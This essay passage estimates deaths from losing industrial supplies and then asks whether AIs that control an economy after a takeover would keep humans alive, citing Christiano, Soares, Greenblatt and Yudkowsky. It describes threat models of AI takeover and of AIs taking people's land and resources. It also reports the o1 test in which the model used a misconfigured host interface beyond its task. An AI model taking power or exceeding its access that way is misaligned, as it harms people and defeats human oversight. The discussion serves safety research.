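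A famine leaves a population smaller than expected partly because fewer children are born, and those missing births should not be counted as deaths. Women conceive less often in a famine, and couples put off having children. Basil Ashton and colleagues estimated in 1984 that China's famine of 1958–61 killed about 30 million people and prevented or postponed about 33 million births. Counting the whole gap between China's expected and actual population after the famine as deaths would therefore roughly double the toll.

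The number of people that land can support also differs from the number who would survive a sudden loss of supplies. North America could grow more than enough food for its people even at pre-industrial yields, but many people in its cities could still starve. In other places, stored food could keep more people alive for a few months than the land could support permanently.

### A formula for hunger deaths

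Two short calculations combine the harvest, the slack and the way people share:

food per person = 3,000 × (1 − L) × (1 + r) × d

share who die of hunger = 1 − h − (food per person − 3,000 × h) / m

L is the share of the harvest lost, d is the share of food that still gets to people compared with today, and r is the extra food from redirecting crops. The earlier calorie budget gives an r of 0.3 if people eat all the crops that now go to fuel and other non-food uses. Eating all the animal feed as well would add 0.7.

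In the second line, h is the share of people who keep eating 3,000 calories a day, and m is the smallest daily ration on which the others can live. The formula assumes that the others divide their food to keep as many people alive as possible. If the answer is negative, there is enough food for everyone. The results below are for a population of 8.3 billion. They are illustrations, because nobody knows the right values for a shortage on this scale.

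### If only synthetic nitrogen stops

In the nitrogen-only case, trucks and ships still run, so d is 1. The illustration covers the years after the nitrogen left in the soil has begun to run down. It assumes that the richer half of the world keeps today's average diet and that everyone else needs 1,800 calories a day.

| Nitrogen-only case | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest lost | 30% | 40% | 50% |
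| Fuel and other non-food crops that people eat | All | All | Half |
| Animal feed that people eat | None | None | None |
| Illustrative toll | Almost none | 280 million (3%) | 3.1 billion (38%) |

In the middle case, food per person is 3,000 × 0.6 × 1.3, or 2,340 calories. The richer half uses 1,500 of these, averaged over the whole population. The remaining 840 can keep 47% of the population alive out of the poorer 50%, so 3% die. Even in the low case, high food prices would kill some of the poorest people, but the formula doesn't include these deaths.

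The death toll depends most on how much grain people redirect. If they redirected none in the middle case, 2.8 billion people would die. If they ate all the fuel crops and only 5% of the animal feed, there would be enough food for everyone. The toll also depends on how many people keep their usual diet. If 70% did so instead of half, the toll in the middle case would rise to 1.4 billion.

The high result is close to the popular claim that half of humanity would die, but it requires much more than the loss of fertilizer. People would also have to keep using food for fuel and animal feed while billions starved. Export bans could produce a similar outcome even if no government wanted it.

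### If all industrial supplies stop

The total-loss case needs a higher minimum ration, about 2,100 calories a day, because many people would do by hand the work that machines do now. The illustration assumes that 20% of people, mainly farmers and others who control grain, eat as much as the average person does now, and that all fuel crops are used as food.

| Total-loss case, first five years | Low | Middle | High |
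|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest lost | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Animal feed that people eat | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Food that still gets to people, compared with today | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Later deaths from disease and violence | Counted separately | 5% of survivors | 10% of survivors |
| Illustrative toll | 100 million (1%) | 3.2 billion (38%) | 6.5 billion (79%) |

The low case has 100 million deaths, none from starvation. Of these, 14 million are patients who need constant treatment. The rest come from five years of dirty water, cold homes and untreated illness, using roughly the yearly figures given earlier. This is close to the best outcome anyone could hope for, because it assumes that governments have a plan and that people follow it.

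In the middle case, hunger kills 2.9 billion people, and disease and violence later kill almost 300 million more. The estimate depends most on how much of the food reaches people. With everything else unchanged, hunger deaths would fall to zero if 90% of the food reached people and rise to about 6 billion if only 30% did. Raising the harvest loss from 40% to 70% would increase hunger deaths from 1.7 billion to 5.3 billion.

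No modern famine has killed 40% or more of a whole country's population. The Irish famine of the 1840s killed about one person in eight, and more than a million others were able to emigrate. This is a reason to be cautious about estimates that high, but Ireland could import grain, and its cities didn't depend on electric pumps.

### If supplies shrink over fifty years

If supplies decline slowly, the population can shrink without excess deaths. At normal death rates, roughly 3.6 billion of today's 8.3 billion people would still be alive in fifty years. If births averaged 65 million a year, half of today's number, and 95% of those children survived to the end of the period, they would add 3.1 billion, bringing the population to 6.7 billion.

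| Gradual case, fifty years | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average births a year | 65 million | 65 million | 95 million |
| Population at normal death rates | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 8.1 billion |
| People the remaining supplies can keep alive | 7 billion | 5.5 billion | 4 billion |
| Illustrative toll | Almost none | 1.2 billion | 4.1 billion |

The population falls by 2.8 billion in the middle case, from 8.3 to 5.5 billion. Aging and fewer births account for 1.6 billion of the decline, and early deaths account for the other 1.2 billion. The count of early deaths is a minimum, because it leaves out people who die early but would have died before the fifty years were over anyway.

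Spread over fifty years, those deaths would average 24 million a year, on top of about 62 million deaths a year now. They might happen without a single great famine, with people dying at 60 of an untreated infection or a cold winter when they could have lived to 75. A stable population equals its yearly births multiplied by its life expectancy. With 65 million births a year, the population would settle at 4.7 billion if life expectancy were 73, and at 3.9 billion if it were 60.

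Births and supplies have about equal influence on the middle result. If births fell by only about a quarter, to 95 million, deaths would rise from 1.2 billion to 2.6 billion. If supplies could keep only 4 billion people alive instead of 5.5 billion, deaths would rise to 2.7 billion. The same shortage would kill more people if it arrived sooner, in twenty-five years, because fewer people alive today would have died of old age by then.

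### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

The most widely quoted estimate of deaths from a long power failure is that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year. It goes back to a House Armed Services Committee hearing on July 10, 2008, about the electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. The transcript is titled *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2008).

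Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman from Maryland, told the hearing about a novel, *One Second After*, in which a warhead explodes about 300 miles above Nebraska and shuts down the country's infrastructure. A year later, 90% of Americans are dead and only 25,000 people are alive in New York City. Bartlett asked William Graham, the chairman of a commission on the EMP threat, whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He said 10% of the population would be 30 million people, probably about as many as could survive in a basically rural economy.

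Graham's reasoning resembles treating the US population in 1860, 31 million, as the number of people who could survive. But farmland didn't limit the population in 1860, because farmers had yet to plow most of the prairie. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes another member of the commission, who compared a country without power to the America of the 1880s. The population grew from 50 to 63 million in that decade. By the same logic, 79 to 83% of the 300 million Americans of 2008 would have died. The answer depends on the decade chosen, and neither decade's population is an estimate of how many people would survive a sudden return to such conditions.

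The evidence review *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019) found no published model behind the 90% figure. It also says that the commission's chairman, Graham, gave no estimate of deaths, but the hearing transcript shows that he endorsed Bartlett's number. After a critic wrote in 2017 that the figure came from the novel, *EMP threat needs to be taken seriously* (Washington Examiner, 2017) called this "completely false" and quoted Graham's answer. In fact, Bartlett did take the number from the novel, and Graham then supported it with a rough argument about rural life.

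Other critics doubt that an EMP would cause such a long blackout. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Is US vulnerable to EMP attack?*, one skeptic estimates that an explosion over Washington might destroy 30% of the city's electronics. An article in The Space Review argues that much of the grid outside the worst-hit area could restart after a short outage. If these critics are right, a year without power is less likely, but just as many people would die if it happened.

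A 90% death toll is possible, but lower crop yields alone wouldn't cause it. If North American farmers could grow 5,500 calories a day for each person in the original population, as Cole and colleagues estimate for pre-industrial yields, the surviving tenth would need less than 4% of that food. Most of the crop would have to go unplanted, rot or stay out of people's reach. That could plausibly happen in the novel's cities, but 80% of the people in its North Carolina hills also die, even though they could walk to farmland.

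### Published estimates for the whole world

Denkenberger and colleagues' 2021 paper on the loss of electricity and industry estimates how much a worldwide loss of industry would reduce humanity's long-term potential, meaning the value of everything that people might achieve over thousands or millions of years. The average answer in a poll at a 2018 conference was a 16% reduction. A second model, using one of the researchers' own judgments, gave 7%. These percentages could easily be mistaken for the share of people who would die, but the paper doesn't give a death toll.

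The poll offered only broad ranges, such as 1 to 10% and 10 to 100%. Half the respondents chose the highest range, and the model counted each of those answers as 30%. A respondent who expected billions of deaths could still give a low answer if they thought recovery was likely.

Other recent work estimates lost production without converting it into deaths. Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures*, warn that disruptions to trade and farm supplies could cut staple crop production by up to 40%. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would cut industrial output by about 58% in each country and by at least 20% worldwide. Either result could be a starting point for estimating deaths, but the estimate would also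 require assumptions about how the remaining supplies would be shared and delivered.

Luisa Rodriguez comes closer to estimating a death toll in her study of whether the collapse of civilization could cause human extinction. In one of her cases, a disaster such as a pandemic kills half the world's people but leaves roads and power lines intact. She thinks a complete collapse afterwards is unlikely. If food, water and power systems did fail everywhere, she expects that several billion people would survive at first on stored goods. After those ran out, she expects that several tens of millions would survive indefinitely, fewer than 2% of the people alive today.

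That toll is far higher than the high case in the illustrations, but the number of survivors is closer to a cautious minimum than a best guess. Rodriguez estimates that there are 1 to 2 billion subsistence farmers, who grow food mainly for themselves. She assumes that at least 10% of them would keep the land and supplies they need, so more than 50 million people would survive even after half the world had died. For her question, it makes little difference whether 50 million people survive or 2 billion. She says she spent only 5 to 10 hours on this part and relied on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts.

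### Why losing industry wouldn't cause extinction

The loss of industrial supplies could kill most people without coming close to killing everyone. In 1900, 1.6 billion people lived with almost no synthetic fertilizer, and few of them had electricity. In the high total-loss illustration, about 1.8 billion people survive. Even if only a tenth as many survived, 180 million people would remain.

Most city people don't know how to live as people did in 1900. Rodriguez describes European explorers, including the Franklin expedition in the Arctic and the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia, who starved in places where local people ate well. They were fit and well supplied, but they didn't know how to find food there. Subsistence farmers already know how to feed themselves where they live. Many use little fertilizer or fuel, so they could lose both and still harvest a crop. Refugees, raiders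 and disease would be greater dangers to them than the shortages.

A population could recover from very few people. Rodriguez puts the minimum needed to avoid serious inbreeding at 100 to 1,000, with enough of each sex. She also calculates the chance that every surviving group would die out. If 8 million people lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be:

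0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000

The chance of extinction would rise to 45% for 80 groups of 100,000 people, but it is hard to see why groups that large would nearly always die out. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

The calculation assumes that each group's survival is independent of the others'. That is reasonable for droughts or local wars, since a failed harvest in Peru doesn't kill villagers in Nepal. It would be wrong for machines spreading across the planet. To cause extinction, the machines would have to take farmland and fresh water almost everywhere, make the air or climate unlivable, or hunt down the remaining people. The factories in Critch's production web would eventually kill everyone in ways like these, including subsistence farmers.

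## What it would cost an AI-run economy to keep people supplied

Food, clean water and health care for all 8.3 billion people would take about 9% of the energy the world uses now, and less than 0.1% of what an economy a hundred times larger would use. Farmland is harder to spare, because people need about as much of it however large the economy grows. AI systems in control of the economy might not keep people supplied even if it took only a tiny share of resources, and people who study AI disagree about whether such systems would have any reason to do so.

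### Energy for food, water and a decent life

Ammonia plants use 8.6 exajoules a year, about 2% of the world's final energy (the fuel, electricity and heat that reach users). The IEA's *Ammonia Roadmap* puts fertilizer's share of the ammonia at about 70%, so making synthetic nitrogen for crops takes about 6 exajoules a year, or about 1.4% of the world's final energy.

In *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues estimated how much energy it would take to meet people's basic needs. They listed what each person needs, including 2,000 to 2,150 calories of food and 50 liters of water a day, 15 square meters of living space, hospitals, schools and some travel. They then calculated the energy needed to provide each item with very efficient technology, including the energy to build the equipment. For 2050, the total was 15.3 gigajoules per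 person per year, the energy in about 430 liters of diesel. Food accounted for about 3 gigajoules (including cooking and refrigeration), health care for 1.5, and water supply for 0.25.

The table applies these figures to today's population and assumes that energy use grows in proportion to the economy.

| Supplied to 8.3 billion people | Exajoules a year | Share of present energy use | Economy 10 times larger | 100 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
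|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia for fertilizer | 6 | 1.4% | 0.14% | 0.014% | 0.0014% |
| Water supply | 2 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| Health care | 12 | 2.9% | 0.29% | 0.029% | 0.0029% |
| Food | 25 | 5.8% | 0.58% | 0.058% | 0.0058% |
| Food, water and health care | 39 | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| A decent life, very efficiently | 127 | 30% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| A decent life, less efficiently | 332 | 77% | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |

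The 15.3 gigajoule figure is ambitious because it assumes that builders replace nearly all the world's housing with efficient new homes, and that people eat little meat and waste little food. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues got 40 gigajoules, the last row of the table, when they assumed smaller households, more meat, more flying and less advanced technology. Today's food system also uses far more than 25 exajoules. The FAO estimated in 2011 that it used about 95 exajoules, from farm to kitchen.

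Other estimates fall between or close to those in the last two rows. Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021), in *Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world*, assumed current technology and estimated a need of about 17 gigajoules per person, with transport taking the largest share. They also calculated that building the homes, transport and other infrastructure that poor people lack would take a one-time 290 exajoules, less than the world's energy use in a year. Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, put the need at 30% of current energy and resource use. *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed* (2025) found that the world uses about 2.5 times what it would need, which implies a need of 40% of current use, or two-thirds if inequality within countries stays as it is. All four use much the same idea of what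 people need, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent estimates would be.

### Land, heat and sunlight

The 1.6 billion hectares of cropland that feed people cover about 11% of the Earth's land. That share would stay the same if the economy grew a thousandfold, but leaving the land to farmers would mean giving up more as machines found other uses for it. In a sunny place, a solar panel produces about 40 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night. At that rate, the average person's 0.19 hectares of cropland could hold panels producing 77 kilowatts, about 160 times the power that person needs for a decent life.

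Solar panels packed edge to edge could supply ten times present energy use from about 2% of the Earth's land, an area that would fit easily in deserts. Supplying a hundred times present use would take 23% of the land, and a thousand times would take more than twice the land on Earth. Fuel and nuclear power need less space but add heat. At a hundred times present energy use, they would release about 2.7 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface, roughly as much extra heat as human pollution was trapping in 2019. At a thousand times, they would release ten times as much heat, and crops would fail across much of the world. An economy that large would have to move most of its industry into space to leave farmers a livable climate.

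An AI-run economy might take over people's farmland and keep them alive on manufactured food. Factories can already grow edible bacteria on hydrogen made with electricity, though they sell only small amounts. A human body uses about 100 watts. If making one unit of food energy took ten units of electricity, feeding everyone this way would take about 60% as much energy as the world now consumes, but the solar panels would cover an area only an eightieth the size of today's cropland. An economy that used a hundred times as much energy as today's would need about 0.6% of it for this. The owners of the machines might find it cheaper to feed people this way than to leave the land to farmers.

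Sunlight becomes very cheap to spare only after industry has spread far beyond Earth. If machines surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, they could leave a gap so that light still reached Earth. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), calculates the cost as the share of the Sun's light that falls on Earth:

(6.4 million m)² / (4 × (150 billion m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

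That is about half a billionth of the Sun's light, and it is the minimum that collectors would have to let through. The Sun is much wider than Earth, so collectors at Mercury's distance would need to leave a gap wide enough to keep the Sun's whole disk visible from Earth. That gap would let through about 1 part in 70,000 of the Sun's light, though collectors farther out could catch most of what missed Earth.

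An economy that used all the Sun's light would consume nearly 30 trillion times as much energy as the world does now. Long before then, while it was still mostly on Earth, it would heat the air people live in and compete with them for land.

### Why slight concern might be enough

In 2023, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* He guessed that AIs in control would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, and that keeping the Earth livable would slow them by something like a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on many things they care about only slightly, such as treating fictional characters well. Christiano argued that an AI that cared that little about people would still have enough reason to keep them alive.

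A simple calculation supports the month, at least for energy. Suppose supplies for people take a share s of the economy's energy at first and never grow, while everything else goes into growth at rate g. The economy then reaches any given large size later than it otherwise would:

delay = −ln(1 − s) / g

If the economy doubles every year (g = 0.69), providing food, water and health care (s = 0.09) would delay the economy by about seven weeks, and providing a decent life for everyone (s = 0.30) would delay it by six months. These figures leave out land and any limit on heat, which could slow an economy confined to Earth for longer.

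Ryan Greenblatt develops the argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). An AI that plans to use resources across many galaxies has billions of years to do so, and he thinks a delay of under a year would probably reduce what it could ever obtain by well under a billionth. The present cost of 9% therefore matters little to an AI that is patient enough.

An AI's concern for people might come from training, since AIs learn from people and could end up with a messy mixture of goals. An AI might also expect a reward for keeping people alive, perhaps from aliens it could someday meet. More speculatively, people or AIs elsewhere in a very large universe might run simulations in which an AI believes it has taken over, and reward it if it treats people kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a selfish reason to spare people.

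Greenblatt puts the chance of at least slight motivation at 85%, and the chance that it wouldn't be enough at 20%:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, after allowing for AIs that care more than slightly about people and for some that don't want to expand quickly. After adding deaths during the takeover itself and the possibility that AIs want to kill people, he guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, with a 25% chance of extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and speculative, and the numbers are his personal judgments.

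Survival in these estimates doesn't require farms, clinics or cities. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little concern for people might boil the oceans while keeping them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He counts the scans as survival if the people would accept them.

### Why a small cost might go unpaid

Yudkowsky compares the sunlight that reaches Earth to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but the stranger shouldn't expect it, because the small amount matters only if Arnault already wants to spend money that way. Even if he spent his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could pay for fewer than three billion things, out of many more that he could spend it on.

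The AI would accept people's work in exchange for sunlight only if the work were worth more to it than the sunlight. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans and Native Americans could both have gained from peaceful trade. But the colonists could gain more by taking the land. A farmer whose field could produce 160 times the energy the farmer needs would face the same problem.

An AI with modest ambitions might leave the sunlight alone anyway. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at building such an AI, because persistent AIs solve harder problems and earn more. His example is a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the target program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the host machine, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer. The test is evidence that training can produce persistence on an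 assigned task, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an AI would want more resources once its task was done.

None of this contradicts Christiano, who doesn't claim that AIs would keep people alive just because it costs little. Greenblatt agrees that if AIs held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die. The two sides mainly disagree about how likely an AI is to care slightly about people, and what it would do if it did.

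Soares argues that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care about something resembling humans, but expects it to replace humans with a version it liked better. Similarly, a person who loves wild animals might, with enough power, redesign them to never suffer, and they would no longer be the same animals. He also thinks people would be a threat to the AI, because they could build a rival. One commenter replied that guarding against this would take few resources, since the AI could assign several artificial police officers to every person.

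A reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the outline of his argument but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15%. If, as Greenblatt estimated, there is a 20% chance that slight concern isn't enough, it would save people in only 8 to 12% of takeovers, instead of 68%. The reader thought there was about a 1% chance that an AI would learn such concern in training, and attributed most of the rest of the 10 to 15% to possible dealings with aliens.

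An AI's slight concern for people can also give way when sparing them requires a large sacrifice. A participant in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly...* argued that inheriting a small amount of human kindness guarantees very little, because human behavior ranges from Buddha's to Stalin's. A person who normally wouldn't hurt a dog might kill one to feed starving children.

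Human charity gives some support to both sides. The World Food Programme's $12 billion appeal for 2027 is about 0.01% of world output, which is 100,000 times the billionth in Christiano's argument. Governments give the agency billions of dollars a year, so people spend far more on strangers than that argument requires, but the agency expects donations to fall. In an economy a thousand times larger than today's, food, water and health care for everyone would take about 0.009% of its energy, nearly the same share as the appeal. An AI as generous as people are might or might not provide that much. An AI that gave a billionth of each year's budget would fall far short, so the argument that people would take little to supply depends on the AI weighing the resources they need against everything it will ever own.

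### Many firms and no single decision

The published argument is mostly about a single AI, "the AI", as one commenter on Soares's post complained. In an economy of many companies, such as Critch's production web, people could die simply because no company has the job of supplying them.

Suppose a hundred equal firms run an economy ten times larger than today's, and food, water and health care for everyone take 0.9% of its energy. If every firm contributes 0.9% of its energy, none falls behind the others. If one firm supplies everyone alone, it gives up about 90% of its energy and its rivals soon overtake it. Each firm could truthfully say that it can't feed the world without falling behind, even though all of them together easily could. That argument weakens as the economy grows, because at a thousand times today's size, one firm would need only 0.9% of its energy to supply everyone.

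Rivalry also makes delay matter more. A patient AI with no competitors could ignore a seven-week delay, but in an economy that doubles every year, a firm that lost seven weeks would be 9% smaller than its rivals. In a war, that gap could decide the winner. Christiano considers conflict among powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because each AI might take resources from people to avoid losing to the others.

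Commenters on Soares's post disagreed about whether competing AIs would bargain with people. One suggested that the AIs could divide everything among themselves and leave humanity out. Another saw no reason why they should find it easier to deal with each other than with people. A third pointed out that the colonial powers fought each other constantly and still took other people's land. Rivalry among powerful groups therefore doesn't necessarily protect weaker ones, although some colonized peoples did survive by playing one empire against another.

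The cheapest supplies may be more at risk from neglect than from greed. Greenblatt observes that human organizations almost never do a good job on tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to their main work. Supplying the world's insulin for type 1 diabetes, only about 5 tonnes a year, is one such priority. Greenblatt thinks AIs managing a huge industrial expansion might do better, since they could dedicate a system to the job.

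Owners, voters and laws could solve the problem of who pays. If people together kept 1% of an economy a hundred times larger, they would have as much income as the whole world has now. That would easily cover their energy and medicine, but it might not cover farmland. Agriculture produces about 4% of world output, and perhaps a quarter of that is a return to land, so renting all the cropland costs around 1% of world income. If rents rose as fast as the economy, renting it would take people's entire share.

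Voters could forbid machines to use the land. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* argues that under even a vaguely democratic system, most people would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies and would stop anyone from dismantling the Sun. That seems right as long as governments still answer to voters and can enforce their laws against the companies, but Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment gives reasons to doubt both conditions. A 1% tax adopted early, while governments still need people's work and consent, would be easier to defend than one people had to demand later.

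### Evidence that could change the odds

Researchers could test whether AI systems show slight concern for people unprompted. They could give an AI agent a task that harms bystanders unless the agent accepts a small loss, and never mention the bystanders in the instructions. Raising the loss step by step would show roughly how much the agent would give up to protect them. Christiano's view would become more plausible if more capable models gave up as much as weaker ones, even when they believed nobody was watching, while Yudkowsky's would become more plausible if their concern shrank. Soares could still object that a far more capable AI might interpret the same goal differently, which no test of today's systems can rule out.

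It's easier to measure how much a developer would lose to competitors by delaying. Its lead over the next developer, how fast AI-run industry doubles, and the record of agreements in which rivals all give something up matter here. If companies broke promises that delayed them by a few weeks, they would be unlikely to keep one that delayed them by seven weeks.

Where automated companies build and how much they pay for land would help show whether farmland is at risk. Power plants and factories in deserts, at sea or in space would leave room for farms, but it would be a warning if these companies bought good cropland. A factory that fed a town without using farmland would show that people could survive losing their fields, though it would also make taking the fields easier to justify.

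Many countries already require water and power companies to serve unprofitable customers. Data centers that offer to pay more for the same electricity are an early test of whether regulators can enforce those duties, and so of whether law could protect people in an AI-run economy.

Payments from aliens and rewards in simulations are almost impossible to test. Soares said one of the decision-theory arguments for cooperating with distant civilizations had looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it closely. The person who started the discussion of whether AIs would be slightly nice felt that the exchange between him, Christiano and Yudkowsky was unresolved. Levin was still discussing Greenblatt's estimates in 2026 in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. Estimates of survival that depend mainly on aliens or simulations deserve less weight than those based on how AI systems behave and who can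 make their owners pay.
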